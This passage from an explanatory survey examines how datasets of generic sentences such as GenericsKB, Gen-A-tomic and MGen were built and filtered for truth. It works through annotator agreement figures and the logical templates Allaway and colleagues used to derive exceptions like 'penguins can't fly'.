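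The constraints also affect which facts the corpus can contain. Gen-A-tomic has many claims about abilities because "can" is one of the standard openings, whereas GenericsKB's rules probably removed most such claims. Gen-A-tomic likely has few negative sentences such as "penguins do not fly", because the nine openings for GenericsKB nouns are all affirmative and the list of blocked connectives includes "not", "no", "nor" and "neither". Some negations could still get through with words missing from the list, such as "never". Allaway and colleagues later used a related form of constrained decoding to generate exceptions.

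The language model generated ten continuations for each of 1.6 million prompts, producing about 16 million statements. This took around 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Self-imitation

The decoding constraints make sentences look like generics but do not make them more likely to be true. In the first round, fewer than half of the statements were valid, and the truth filter discarded most of them.

Bhagavatula and colleagues then used the sentences that passed to improve the model. They call this self-imitation, after a method in reinforcement learning in which a program learns to repeat its own past actions that turned out better than expected. Each round has three steps:

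1. GPT-2 XL generates statements with constrained decoding.
2. The truth filter scores them, and the program keeps those above a cut-off.
3. The researchers fine-tune GPT-2 XL on the statements they kept, which means that they continue its training so that it gives those sentences a higher probability.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned model. The accuracy of the unfiltered statements rose from 45% in the first round to 58% in the second and 62% in the third. Fine-tuning took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, which is little computation compared with generating the corpus.

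The second gain was 4 points, much smaller than the first gain of 13. The team did not establish when the improvement would stop, and three rounds are too few to tell whether 62% is close to the limit.

GPT-2 XL gets no new facts from this process. It learns which of its own sentences the filter accepts, so it also learns the filter's mistakes. Bhagavatula and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which a model learned to write programs from its own output, with a compiler as a dependable check. A filter for generics is less reliable because people find generics hard to judge.

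A model could also become more accurate by making safer claims. Gen-A-tomic contains both "A board game can be fun" and "A board game may have fun components", and it is hard to imagine a board game that would prove either wrong. Four of the nine relational phrases for GenericsKB nouns contain "can", "may" or "should", so such sentences are probably common. They count the same as more informative sentences in the accuracy figures.

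### The comparison with GPT-3

Bhagavatula and colleagues tested I2D2 against text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set aside 300 concepts with an average of 40 prompts each, and both systems completed every prompt ten times. GPT-3 also received a short instruction to write generally true statements and six examples, such as "Violins are used for music". The researchers randomly drew four statements per concept from each system, 2,400 in all, and three crowdworkers judged each statement.

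I2D2 had an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3. Average precision measures how well a system ranks its true statements above its false ones. It is the mean of the precision values at each true statement in the ranked list. If a list of four runs true, true, false, true, the precisions at the true statements are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. If the false statement moves to second place, the precisions are 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and the average falls to 0.81.

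Those two lists contain exactly the same statements, so ranking alone can produce a gap as large as the one between I2D2 and GPT-3. I2D2 ranked its statements with a truth filter trained on about 12,000 human-labelled statements. GPT-3's ranking used only perplexity, which reflects how predictable a sentence is and is at best an indirect sign of truth. The result supports the claim that a small model with constraints, fine-tuning and a trained filter outperformed a large model with a short prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 XL had become better than GPT-3 at producing true generics.

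Some of GPT-3's errors may also come from prompts that are hard to complete sensibly. GPT-3 generated "Board games can be attached to the wall", and GPT-2 XL's unconstrained output also includes sentences that begin "Board games can be attached to", so both models were presumably completing the same awkward opening.

The comparison used one model from the early 2020s and one prompt, so it can't show how a current model would do and is now mainly of historical interest.

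### The size of Gen-A-tomic

Published descriptions of Gen-A-tomic's size seem to conflict. Bhagavatula and colleagues mention 16 million generated statements and call the corpus more than twice as large as GenericsKB. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues give its size as more than 8 million. On the I2D2 release page, Bhagavatula and colleagues provide separate corpus files for the three rounds (0, 1 and 2) but no total.

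The 16 million statements are the candidates before filtering, and the finished corpus is smaller. Whether it is "more than twice as large" as GenericsKB depends on which version of GenericsKB is meant. The complete collection has 3,433,000 sentences. Twice that is about 6.9 million, which fits a corpus of more than 8 million. Bhagavatula and colleagues also say at one point that GenericsKB has 14 million statements, but this must be a mistake, since twice 14 million would be more than all the candidates they generated. The figure may come from the ARC corpus, which had 14 million sentences before cleaning.

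The best figure is therefore more than 8 million statements after filtering, or about half of the candidates. That share is plausible, since 45% to 62% of the raw statements were valid. The exact number depends on the round and the filter's cut-off, so anyone who uses the corpus should report both.

A group called tasksource uploaded a much smaller dataset, also named *I2D2*, to Hugging Face. It has between 10,000 and 100,000 rows and is meant for training classifiers. It appears to contain the human-labelled statements for the truth filter, not Gen-A-tomic itself.

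### Generation with newer models

No comparable corpus from a newer model seems to have appeared. In 2025 Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues still listed Gen-A-tomic as the largest synthetic collection of generics. They used GPT-4 only to write non-generic training sentences for their classifier. More recent work, such as that of Abassy and colleagues, has focused on how models judge generics that people supply.

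Much of I2D2's procedure would probably be unnecessary with a current model. I2D2 constrained function words and connectives to get short, general sentences from a model that couldn't follow instructions. A newer model can write such sentences when asked, and it would probably make fewer factual errors.

Checking the output would still be difficult. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues chose natural sentences because they thought nobody could assess whether synthetic generics are acceptable without either assuming a theory of what generics mean or paying for extensive human annotation. Bhagavatula and colleagues paid for annotation, and their truth filter depends on the resulting labels.

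## Filtering candidate sentences for truth

Extraction and generation both produce millions of candidate sentences, many of which are false or make no sense out of context. GenericsKB and Gen-A-tomic both used paid annotators to judge about 10,000 candidates, trained a classifier to predict the judgments, and ran it on the rest. MGen also used a classifier, but to separate generics from other sentences rather than to catch false ones.

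The three teams also asked their annotators different questions.

### What the annotators had to decide

For GenericsKB, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each sentence expressed a "useful, general truth" about the world. The possible answers were yes, no and unsure. The team told workers to reject a sentence on any of five grounds:

1. It doesn't stand on its own ("Free parking is provided").
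2. It is subjective or not useful ("Life is too serious, sometimes").
3. It is vague ("All cats are essentially cats").
4. It is about people or companies ("Apple makes lots of iPhones").
5. It is incorrect in isolation ("All maps are hand-drawn").

Only the last ground concerns falsehood. It is true that Apple makes lots of iPhones and that cats are cats, so a "no" label in GenericsKB doesn't necessarily mean that a sentence is false.

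For I2D2, the system that produced Gen-A-tomic, Bhagavatula and colleagues asked workers whether each claim was generally true. Workers could choose "(Generally) True", "(Generally) False", "Don't Know" or "Huh?!?", which was for claims that were garbled, vague or too specific to judge. Under the instructions, "During Christmas you buy gifts" counts as true, although some people don't buy any. The team also asked workers not to "make excuses for false claims". "A dog can have five legs" therefore counts as false, even though a dog could conceivably be born with five, and so does "Parrots can be found under a pool", which would need a special story to be true, such as the parrot being a toy.

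These examples direct workers towards what is ordinary rather than what is merely possible. The instructions explain the Christmas example as "mostly true", which is close to reading the generic as if it began with "most". They give no guidance on sentences such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", where most members of the kind lack the property.

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues asked the annotators who checked MGen to label each sentence "Generic", "Particular" or "Unclear", but did not ask them whether it was true. "Tigers in zoos are violent" counts as generic and "Tigers in this zoo are violent" as particular. "Tigers are also like this" also counts as generic, although readers can't tell from the sentence alone what "like this" means.

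The table applies the three sets of instructions to five sentences. The verdicts on Apple for GenericsKB, on fleas for I2D2, and on "Tigers have stripes" and "Tigers are also like this" for MGen come from the instructions. The other verdicts are those a careful annotator would probably give.

| Sentence | GenericsKB: a useful, general truth? | I2D2: generally true? | MGen: generic? |
|---|---|---|---|
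| Tigers have stripes | yes | true | generic |
| Ravens are white | no | false | generic |
| Apple makes lots of iPhones | no | true | particular |
| Tigers are also like this | no | "Huh?!?" | generic |
| A flea can accelerate faster than the Space Shuttle | yes or unsure | "Don't Know", unless the worker happens to know | generic |

### GenericsKB's labels and classifier

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues drew 10,000 sentences at random from their 3.4 million candidates and had two people judge each one. They scored yes as 1, unsure as 0.5 and no as 0, and averaged the two scores. An average of 0.5 can mean that both people were unsure or that one said yes and the other no.

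The two annotators gave the same answer 70.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. About a third of the answers they agreed on were yes and two thirds were no. If they had answered only yes or no, these figures would give a kappa of about 0.37. The higher published value suggests that many of the disagreements were between a definite answer and "unsure", which is a milder disagreement than yes against no. Still, the annotators disagreed on about 30% of the sentences, so the classifier had to learn from labels that another pair would often have changed.

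The team used 70% of the labelled sentences to train a classifier, 10% to adjust it and 20%, or about 2,000 sentences, to test it. The classifier was built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and scored 83% on the test sentences. If the split among the agreed answers holds for the whole test set, a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, making about twice as many errors as the classifier.

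### What the 0.23 cut-off keeps and loses

For GenericsKB-Best, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues kept the extracted sentences that scored above 0.23. Classifiers that choose between two answers usually use a cut-off of 0.5. The team chose a lower one because, when they compared the scores with human labels, 0.23 corresponded to an average human score of 0.5, above which a sentence was more likely good than bad. "Aardvarks are very gentle animals" has a score of 0.36 in Hugging Face's documentation, and the sentence about tree rings in the previous examples scored 0.35. A cut-off of 0.5 would exclude both sentences.

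The cut-off kept 774,621 of 3,433,000 sentences, or 22.6%. Two annotators each judged 100 of the kept sentences by the same "useful, general truth" standard and accepted 85% on average. At that rate, about 116,000 of the kept sentences would fail that standard. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from 60,000 to 170,000.

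The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many good sentences the filter discarded. If a third of all the candidates were good, the same share as among the answers on which annotators agreed, the numbers to the nearest thousand would be as follows.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 658,000 | 116,000 | 775,000 |
| Discarded | 486,000 | 2,172,000 | 2,658,000 |
| Total | 1,144,000 | 2,289,000 | 3,433,000 |

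On these numbers, the filter was right about 82% of the time, close to the classifier's 83% on its test set. The two figures come from different samples, and the team may have used a different cut-off for the test, so the match supports this estimate but doesn't prove it.

If the estimate is about right, the filter discarded more than four in ten of the good sentences, and about four good sentences for every bad one it let through. This trade-off is sensible for a researcher who wants clean examples, but the full collection is better for checking whether people have written down a particular fact. A sentence's absence from GenericsKB-Best is very weak evidence that it is false.

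### Gen-A-tomic's truth filter

Bhagavatula and colleagues trained their filter, a RoBERTa-Large classifier, on about 12,000 labelled statements, up to four for each of roughly 3,000 concepts they had set aside. RoBERTa-Large is a language model with 354 million parameters that Facebook developed from BERT.

The I2D2 team selected 168 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, based on their performance in a paid trial. I2D2 reports that at least two of the three workers judging each statement agreed 92.5% of the time. This is hard to compare with GenericsKB's 70.1%, which required both of two people to agree. With only two possible answers, at least two of three people must always agree. I2D2 had four answers, but workers probably chose two of them much less often. If workers chose "true" 60% of the time, "false" 30% and the other two 5% each, three workers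 answering at random in those proportions would still produce a matching pair 88% of the time.

Kappa would have corrected for this. Bhagavatula and colleagues left it out because it can be misleadingly low when most labels are the same, and they expected most statements to be valid. That concern is reasonable for GPT-3's statements, about 82% of which were valid, but less so for their own system's unfiltered statements, of which only 45% to 62% were valid. The published figure doesn't show whether I2D2's workers agreed more than GenericsKB's did.

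The filter helped, since people judged over 90% of the statements in the filtered corpus to be valid. An error rate just under 10% would still leave several hundred thousand invalid statements in a corpus of more than 8 million.

A later test shows that I2D2's filter works well on only a narrow range of statements. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), a team that included I2D2 co-author Yejin Choi, compared several programs that judge whether everyday statements are plausible in *Vera*. They turned each possible answer to a multiple-choice question into a statement and checked whether a program gave the correct one the highest score. They also included some yes-or-no questions. I2D2's filter averaged 55%, 55% and 67% on three groups of benchmarks, while Vera, the team's own classifier, averaged 86%, 82% and 83%.

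The gap nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues used statements that I2D2 had generated. Vera was only 2 percentage points better than I2D2's filter, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The comparison on the other benchmarks favors Vera, which has about 14 times as many parameters as I2D2's filter and trained on about 7 million statements, including examples from the first group of benchmarks. Even so, a researcher who wants to run I2D2's filter on sentences from another source, such as a newer language model, should have people label a sample first.

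A score can also become outdated when someone edits the sentence. For their work on exceptions, Allaway and colleagues took 768 of I2D2's test statements that the filter had scored at 0.5 or higher and excluded those about people and actions, leaving 653. They then removed words such as "usually" and made hedged claims more definite, for instance by changing "may have to be" to "must be". These edits made the claims stronger than the ones the filter had scored, so a statement that was true before could be false afterward.

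### MGen's filter for generic sentences

The classifier behind MGen has a different job. Its candidates already have a bare plural subject and a present-tense verb, and it has to separate "tigers have stripes" from sentences such as "Blue arrows indicate acceleration". Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues trained it, again using RoBERTa, on 4,910 sentences:

| Training sentences | Number |
|---|---|
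| Generics from GenericsKB-Best | 2,500 |
| Non-generics that GPT-4 wrote | 2,039 |
| Non-generics from MGen's candidates | 310 |
| Generics from MGen's candidates | 61 |

They built this set in stages. After training a first version of the model, they looked for candidates it got wrong, added these to the training data and asked GPT-4 to write similar ones. Many of the resulting sentences refer to figures and equations or begin with a stray section title, as in "Introduction Transformers are function approximators".

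The classifier is not trained to reject false generics. The negative examples in this training set are sentences that are ungrammatical, badly split or about particular things, and the positive examples include any errors in GenericsKB-Best.

The classifier had an F1 score of over 0.97 on a test set of 3,622 sentences. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 only if both are perfect. The result is less impressive than it looks because 2,873 of the test sentences were generics, so a program that called every sentence generic would have a precision of 0.79, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.88. GPT-4 also wrote the other 749 test sentences, so they may have been easier to classify than the awkward sentences on real web pages.

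Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.8 after looking through the data. About 22% of the candidates without a quantifier passed, compared with 52% of those that started with "most" and 9% of those that started with "no". The program removes any opening quantifier before scoring a sentence, so "No birds have feathers" would get the same score as "Birds have feathers". This is reasonable for testing whether a sentence generalizes, but not for testing whether it is true.

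Two annotators then checked 300 sentences from the finished dataset. Of their 600 labels, 87.17% were "Generic", 7.5% "Unclear" and 5.33% "Particular". If the sample is typical, more than half a million of MGen's 4.1 million sentences are particular or unclear.

The annotators agreed on 82% of the sentences. That is higher than the 70.1% for GenericsKB, but "Generic" was such a common answer that they would often have agreed by luck. If both used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would be about 77% (0.87² + 0.075² + 0.053²), and kappa would be:

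(0.82 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.22

The low kappa suggests that the annotators seldom marked the same sentences as bad. It doesn't show that they were careless, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same, as Bhagavatula and colleagues warned. One annotator labelled "Puppets are fun to include too" as particular and the other as unclear, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.86. The annotators also disagreed about "Players get sets by asking another player for a specific card", which is presumably from the rules of one card game but could be about card players in general.

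### Why GenericsKB scored 85% in one audit and 76% in another

Bhagavatula and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge 1,000 statements sampled from GenericsKB-Best and their own corpus, Gen-A-tomic. Workers accepted 76% of the GenericsKB sentences (75% in the paper's introduction) and over 90% of those from Gen-A-tomic. Two years earlier, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues had reported 85% for GenericsKB.

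The earlier audit covered only 100 sentences, so chance could explain part of the gap between 85% and 76%, but probably not all of it. A more likely cause is that the audits covered different kinds of sentences. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues checked only sentences that their program had extracted from text. Bhagavatula and colleagues describe sampling from the "best 1M", and a program assembled about a quarter of those million sentences from databases, such as "Aardvarks have (part) corpi". If 85% of the extracted sentences and 48% of the assembled ones are good, the overall figure would be 76%. Judging by the aardvark entries, 48% is believable. The mix of sentences could therefore explain the whole difference, but neither team published separate figures for the two kinds.

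The questions also differed, and the effect of that is harder to predict. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues set a stricter standard in one respect, because they required a sentence to be useful. But I2D2's workers could answer "Don't Know", and GenericsKB has many sentences about specialized subjects. A worker who has never heard of orpiment can't honestly mark a true sentence about it as true. Gen-A-tomic has fewer such sentences, because its builders chose everyday concepts and often generated safe claims about what a thing can or may be.

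Gen-A-tomic also had an advantage because its builders collected the 12,000 labels for training its filter with the same instructions and procedure as their evaluation labels. The filter therefore learned to predict the kind of judgment used in the evaluations. GenericsKB's filter was trained on different workers' answers to a different question.

The comparison also depends on the cut-offs. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues set their cut-off to keep any sentence that was more likely to be good than bad, which let in many borderline cases. A higher cut-off could have made GenericsKB-Best more precise but smaller. A fairer test would take equal numbers of extracted sentences and generated statements at several cut-offs and ask workers who had labelled neither training set to judge them.

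The audit suggests that a random row from the released Gen-A-tomic dataset is more likely to be a true everyday statement than a random row from the other released dataset. It doesn't show that generating generics is inherently more accurate than extracting them.

MGen's 87.17% is the share of sentences that are generic, whether or not they are true, so it shouldn't be ranked with the other two scores. For example, "Democrats are control freaks" is in MGen and would count towards that percentage.

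### The errors that get through

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues give three examples of bad sentences that passed their filter: "All results are confidential", "Complications are usually infrequent" and a joke that defines democracy as four wolves and a lamb voting on lunch. The first two omit necessary context (which results, and complications of what), and the third is a metaphor.

They also compare "Murder is illegal" with "Parking is illegal". The two sentences have the same grammar, and both could be true where they first appeared, but only the one about murder is true as a general statement. To tell them apart, a reader has to know that parking is legal in most places and that people who call it illegal usually mean a particular street. The classifier classified each sentence without context, although its builders had stored the neighbouring sentences for most of the collection. Those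 sentences would often have shown that the subject was a particular car park. MGen's classifier also works without context, even though the dataset includes the whole document.

The first figure in the GenericsKB paper contains another error, which the paper doesn't mention. The figure lists seven sentences about trees as examples from the collection, including "Trees live in cavities or hollows". This is false, and the sentence probably came from a passage about animals that live in tree cavities. It looks like a good generic because it is short and grammatical and has a plural subject. The figure gives no score for it, so it may have scored below 0.23 and be missing from GenericsKB-Best. But if the dataset's builders could overlook this sentence in a list of seven, users are unlikely to notice similar ones among hundreds of thousands.

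Some users of GenericsKB don't check whether its sentences are true. To train Vera, Liu and colleagues used the sentences as examples of correct statements and made incorrect ones by replacing their subjects with random subjects from the same collection. At the precision the two audits measured, 15% to 24% of the supposedly correct sentences would have been bad. Because the team knew that data from knowledge bases was noisy, they used it only for a first stage of training, then moved on to cleaner questions and answers. Vera still did better with this first stage than without it, so data with this many errors can be useful for training even if it is unsuitable as an answer key.

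### What a score measures

A GenericsKB score predicts how crowdworkers would answer a question that combines truth with usefulness, clarity and subject matter. A sentence may score low because it is false, because it is about a company, or because it needs context. The dataset's Hugging Face page is inconsistent about what the score measures, describing it in one place as the degree to which a sentence is a "useful, general truth" and in another as the sentence's "genericness".

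A score from I2D2's filter is closer to an estimate of truth, but it reflects the judgments of a particular group of people. Bhagavatula and colleagues report that over 90% of their annotators were English speakers from the United States, and they warn that the corpus mostly reflects North American generalizations. This matters more for "During Christmas you buy gifts" than for "dogs have four legs".

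MGen's score measures only whether a sentence is generic. It isn't a probability, since several examples that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues give have scores above 1. The cut-offs of 0.8 in MGen, 0.5 in I2D2 and 0.23 in GenericsKB are on different scales, so a researcher who merges the datasets can't use a single threshold for all of them.

None of the scores measures prevalence. A filter may score "tigers have stripes" above "ducks lay eggs" without having learned what share of tigers have stripes or what share of ducks lay eggs. The scores also don't distinguish between reasons for accepting a generic. Bhagavatula and colleagues tried to have crowdworkers sort statements into types, including striking ones such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". Workers found this very difficult and often disagreed, partly because they didn't know the facts, and the team dropped the labels.

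Psychologists have collected more detailed judgments by asking several separate questions about each generic. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) used four questions, with 84 participants and 208 generics. For "Airplanes have seatbelts", some participants rated how true the statement was, while others rated how true it was that airplanes have seatbelts *because they are airplanes*. The second question tests whether people see the property as part of being that kind of thing. The other two measured prevalence and cue validity. No participant answered more than one question about the same generic, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another.

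Each sentence received about ten answers to each question. Labelling GenericsKB's 10,000 training sentences this way would take about 400,000 judgments, compared with the 20,000 actually collected.

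## Defining exceptions and instantiations

A truth filter may give "birds can fly" a high score, but the score doesn't show which birds can fly and which can't. In *Penguins Don't Fly* (released in 2022, published in 2023), Allaway and colleagues set out to generate examples of both kinds automatically for several hundred generics, so they needed a definition of an exception precise enough for a program to follow.

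In their definition, a generic is a kind *K* and a property *P* joined by a relation *r*. In "birds can fly", *K* is birds, *r* is "can" and *P* is "fly". What counts as an exception depends on how closely people connect the property with the kind, so the first step is to sort generics by type.

### Three types of generic

Sarah-Jane Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg distinguished five types of generic in work published between 2007 and 2009. Allaway and colleagues merged these into three.

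| Type | Earlier types it covers | How the property relates to the kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-definitional | quasi-definitional | people treat it as essential and assume that every member has it | Stars produce radiation |
| Principled | principled | it is common, and people see it as inherent in the kind | Birds can fly |
| | striking | it is uncommon and often dangerous, but people think members are disposed to have it | Sharks attack swimmers |
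| Characterizing | majority characteristic | most members have it, with no deeper connection | Cars have radios |
| | minority characteristic | a minority have it, with no deeper connection | Lions have manes |

The word "principled" comes from the psychologists Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham, who studied properties that people think things have because of the kind of thing they are. Flying is such a property for birds, although an animal can be a bird without flying.

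Allaway and colleagues group striking generics, such as "Sharks attack swimmers", with generics like "Birds can fly" because they think some further fact makes each kind true. Birds can fly because they have wings, and sharks attack swimmers because, people assume, any shark would do so given the chance. This grouping is questionable because Prasada's experiments separated the two kinds, distinguishing "Tigers have stripes" from "Mosquitoes carry malaria".

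The characterizing type is also a little unclear. The main text of *Penguins Don't Fly* describes the link between kind and property as non-accidental, but the appendix says the link in "lions have manes" might be accidental.

### Deriving owls and penguins

Allaway and colleagues give each type a logical form, in which ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The form for a quasi-definitional generic is:

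*K*(*x*) ∧ *r*(*x*, *y*) ⇒ *P*(*y*)

In words, if *x* belongs to the kind and has the relation to *y*, then *y* is the property. For a principled generic, the relation and the property change places:

*K*(*x*) ∧ *P*(*y*) ⇒ *r*(*x*, *y*)

This means that if *x* belongs to the kind and *y* is the property, then *x* has the relation to *y*. A characterizing generic takes one of these two forms, depending on its interpretation. In every case, *x* can be an individual, such as "my parrot", or a subtype, such as "owls".

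"Birds can fly" is principled, so the derivation goes like this:

1. The generic becomes bird(*x*) ∧ fly(*y*) ⇒ can(*x*, *y*). If *x* is a bird and *y* is flying, then *x* can do *y*.
2. For an instantiation, "and" replaces the arrow, which gives bird(*x*) ∧ fly(*y*) ∧ can(*x*, *y*). Owls are birds and can fly, so "owls can fly" is an instantiation.
3. For an exception, the whole implication has to be false. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives bird(*x*) ∧ fly(*y*) ∧ ¬can(*x*, *y*). Penguins are birds and can't fly, so "penguins can't fly" is an exception.

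The second step is needed because logicians count an implication as true whenever its first part is false. An airplane isn't a bird, so "airplanes can fly" satisfies the original formula, but it isn't evidence about birds.

"Stars produce radiation" is quasi-definitional, and its exceptions come out differently:

1. The generic becomes star(*x*) ∧ produce(*x*, *y*) ⇒ radiation(*y*). If *x* is a star and produces *y*, then *y* is radiation.
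2. Replacing the arrow gives star(*x*) ∧ produce(*x*, *y*) ∧ radiation(*y*). "The sun produces radiation" fits.
3. Negating the implication gives star(*x*) ∧ produce(*x*, *y*) ∧ ¬radiation(*y*), which describes a star that produces something other than radiation.
4. "Something other than radiation" is too broad, because it includes movies, which have nothing to do with the generic. Allaway and colleagues therefore replace ¬radiation(*y*) with ~radiation(*y*), where ~*P* stands for what they call the exoproperty of *P*: a different property that is relevant in the context. Their example of an exception is "stars produce light".

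Both forms have the same three components and produce the same kind of instantiation. The type of generic matters only for exceptions, because it determines which component an exception must negate.

Taken literally, the forms are universal claims, so a single penguin would make the one about birds false. They are useful for finding exceptions, but they can't be what the generics mean. The form for "sharks attack swimmers" is that every shark attacks every swimmer, which makes nearly every shark an exception. Allaway and colleagues accept this because they think such a generic implies that the property is much more common than it really is.

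### Two kinds of exception

The penguin is the familiar kind of exception, a member that lacks the property. The linguist Yael Greenberg (2007) explained such exceptions by their causes. According to the summary of her account in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024), "birds fly" implies that something about birds, such as working wings, enables them to fly, and a bird is an exception if something blocks that cause. A broken wing can block it, and so can wings that are too small for the body, like a penguin's. This explains well why penguins don't refute "birds fly", but it is hard to turn into a program, which would need information about the cause behind every generic.

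The exception about stars and light is different because it gives an alternative property of stars. All stars produce radiation, so many people wouldn't call it an exception. *Know your exceptions* (2024), a paper on representing exceptions in stores of knowledge, describes generalizations with exceptions as ones that fail to apply in some cases, and uses penguins, ostriches and emus as exceptions to "birds fly". "Stars produce radiation" doesn't fail in any case just because stars also produce something else.

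Allaway and colleagues defend the wider notion by arguing that an exception contradicts a universal reading of a generic, not the generic itself. "Penguins can't fly" contradicts "all birds can fly" but not "birds can fly", which is also true. Allaway and colleagues get four universal readings by adding "all" or "only" to the kind or the property.

| Reading of "birds can fly" | What counts against it |
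|---|---|
| All birds can fly | a bird that can't fly, such as a penguin |
| Birds can only fly | something else that birds can do, such as sing |
| Only birds can fly | something else that can fly, such as a bat |
| Birds can fly in all ways | a kind of flight that birds can't manage |

The first two readings are about birds, and the last two are about flying. Allaway and colleagues say they deal only with readings about the kind (here, birds), which leaves "all birds can fly" and "birds can only fly". They pair principled generics with "all" because it concerns how many members of the kind have the property, and quasi-definitional generics with "only" because, in their view, it concerns how far the property defines the kind.

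The step from "defining" to "only" is weak. If a property defines a kind, every member should have it, but members can have other properties too. For example, triangles must have three sides, but they also have three angles. The more convincing reason for using "only" is practical. When every member has the property, "all" has no exceptions, so a system that looked for one would find nothing.

The wider notion is also useful for some everyday generics. Someone who hears that viruses spread through body fluids might conclude that they don't spread any other way, and "viruses are spread in the air" corrects that mistake. Both sentences come from examples that Allaway and colleagues wrote for GPT-3. A knowledge base that stored only the first sentence could mislead people even if that sentence held for every virus.

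### The seven templates

Each logical form describes a set of possible sentences, and Allaway and colleagues turned these sets into seven templates. Each template specifies how a sentence begins and what its ending must mention, and their pipeline fills in specific words. The examples below are theirs.

| Template | Beginning | Ending | Generic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exception) | kind + relation | alternative property | Viruses are spread through body fluids | Viruses are spread in the air |
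| 2 (exception) | subtype of kind + relation | alternative property | Viruses are spread through body fluids | Coronaviruses are spread in the air |
| 3 (exception) | kind + negated relation | subtype of property | Sharks attack swimmers | Sharks don't attack swimmers in the shallows |
| 4 (exception) | subtype of kind + negated relation | property | Birds can fly | Penguins cannot fly |
| 5 (instantiation) | subtype of kind + relation | property | Birds can fly | Seagulls can fly |
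| 6 (instantiation) | kind + relation | subtype of property | Viruses are spread through body fluids | Viruses are spread through saliva |
| 7 (instantiation) | subtype of kind + relation | subtype of property | Ostriches lay eggs | Female ostriches lay large spotted eggs |

Quasi-definitional generics use templates 1 and 2 for their exceptions, principled generics use 3 and 4, and characterizing generics use all four. Templates 5 to 7 apply to every type.

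An instantiation can narrow both the kind and the property, as template 7 does, but no template for negated exceptions narrows both. One that did would produce "Penguins can't fly long distances", which Allaway and colleagues reject as uninformative because it leaves open whether penguins can fly short distances. The negation matters because a bird that can fly long distances can fly, and so supports the generic, whereas a bird that can't fly long distances may still be able to fly.

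The same objection applies to template 3, which also combines a negation with a narrower property. By 2024 Allaway and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. They described their earlier forms as too permissive because these allowed types of flight that birds can't do, such as flying above 20,000 feet, to count as exceptions to "birds can fly", even though a bird that never flies that high can still fly. Template 3 also seems inconsistent with the stated scope of *Penguins Don't Fly*, because its sentences are counterexamples to "birds can fly in all ways", one of the readings about the property that the team had set aside.

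### Light and CD players

The main example of an alternative property, "Stars produce light," has a simpler problem. Light is a form of radiation, so the sentence also fits template 6, the one for instantiations, and counts both for and against the generic.

Allaway and colleagues clearly meant to exclude subtypes. When they illustrate the templates, they forbid "x-rays" as well as "radiation" in an exception to "stars produce radiation". X-rays and visible light are both electromagnetic radiation, so a rule that excludes one should exclude the other. "Stars produce carbon" would have been a better example, since stars do make carbon and it isn't radiation.

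The mistake is easy to correct, but the distinction can be difficult. Allaway and colleagues report that both people and classifiers had trouble deciding, for instance, whether "able to land" is a subtype of "able to move" or an alternative to it. A program that relies on a list of known subtypes will make the same mistake whenever the list is incomplete.

"Cars have radios" raises a different problem. It is a characterizing generic, so it can take either logical form, and Allaway and colleagues give an exception for each. "Newer cars don't have radios" counts against "all cars have radios", a natural overstatement of the generic. "Cars have CD players" counts against "cars have only radios", which few speakers would mean, since read literally it would mean that cars have no other parts, not even wheels.

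Restricting the claim to audio equipment makes it something a person could believe, but "cars have radios" doesn't normally suggest that the only audio equipment in cars is a radio. The same difficulty arises with "lions have manes". According to Allaway and colleagues, if manes have an underlying explanation, such as signalling fitness, the exceptions are cubs and lionesses, but if the connection is accidental, the exceptions are other attributes of lions, such as claws and fur. It is hard to see why an accidental connection would make claws an exception to "lions have manes".

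### Sorting generics into types

The scheme also depends on people being able to tell the types apart. Allaway and colleagues had crowdworkers sort their 653 generics in two passes, with three workers judging each item. The first pass separated characterizing generics from the rest, and the second divided the rest into quasi-definitional and principled. This yielded 296 quasi-definitional, 125 principled and 232 characterizing generics.

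Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.41 in the first pass and 0.58 in the second. If the workers used the labels in about the same proportions as the final split, pairs of workers agreed on about 73% of the generics in the first pass, compared with 54% by chance, and about 82% in the second, compared with 58% by chance. Another group of workers might still have assigned many of the generics a different type.

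A wrong label can change the exceptions completely. If workers had labeled "birds can fly" quasi-definitional, templates 1 and 2 would have applied, and "birds can sing" would count as an exception instead of "penguins can't fly". Wrongly labeling a generic "characterizing" does less harm, because all four exception templates then apply, including the right ones.

Bhagavatula and colleagues dropped similar labels from I2D2 because of low agreement, but gave a rough breakdown for a sample from the first round, with 45% semi-definitional ("laser produces a beam of light"), 35% characterizing and 20% striking or majority. The split in *Penguins Don't Fly* is almost identical, at 45% quasi-definitional, 36% characterizing and 19% principled. This similarity provides only limited support for the categories, because *Penguins Don't Fly* counts majority generics as characterizing, so the smallest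 groups are defined differently, and because similar totals can hide disagreement about individual sentences.

### Replacing types with emphasis

In a 2024 paper with Leslie, Allaway and three of the five co-authors from *Penguins Don't Fly* dropped the three types. Assigning a type means choosing one interpretation of each generic, which is difficult and has to be repeated for every new sentence. They instead assume that any generic can have three interpretations, depending on which part of the sentence a speaker stresses.

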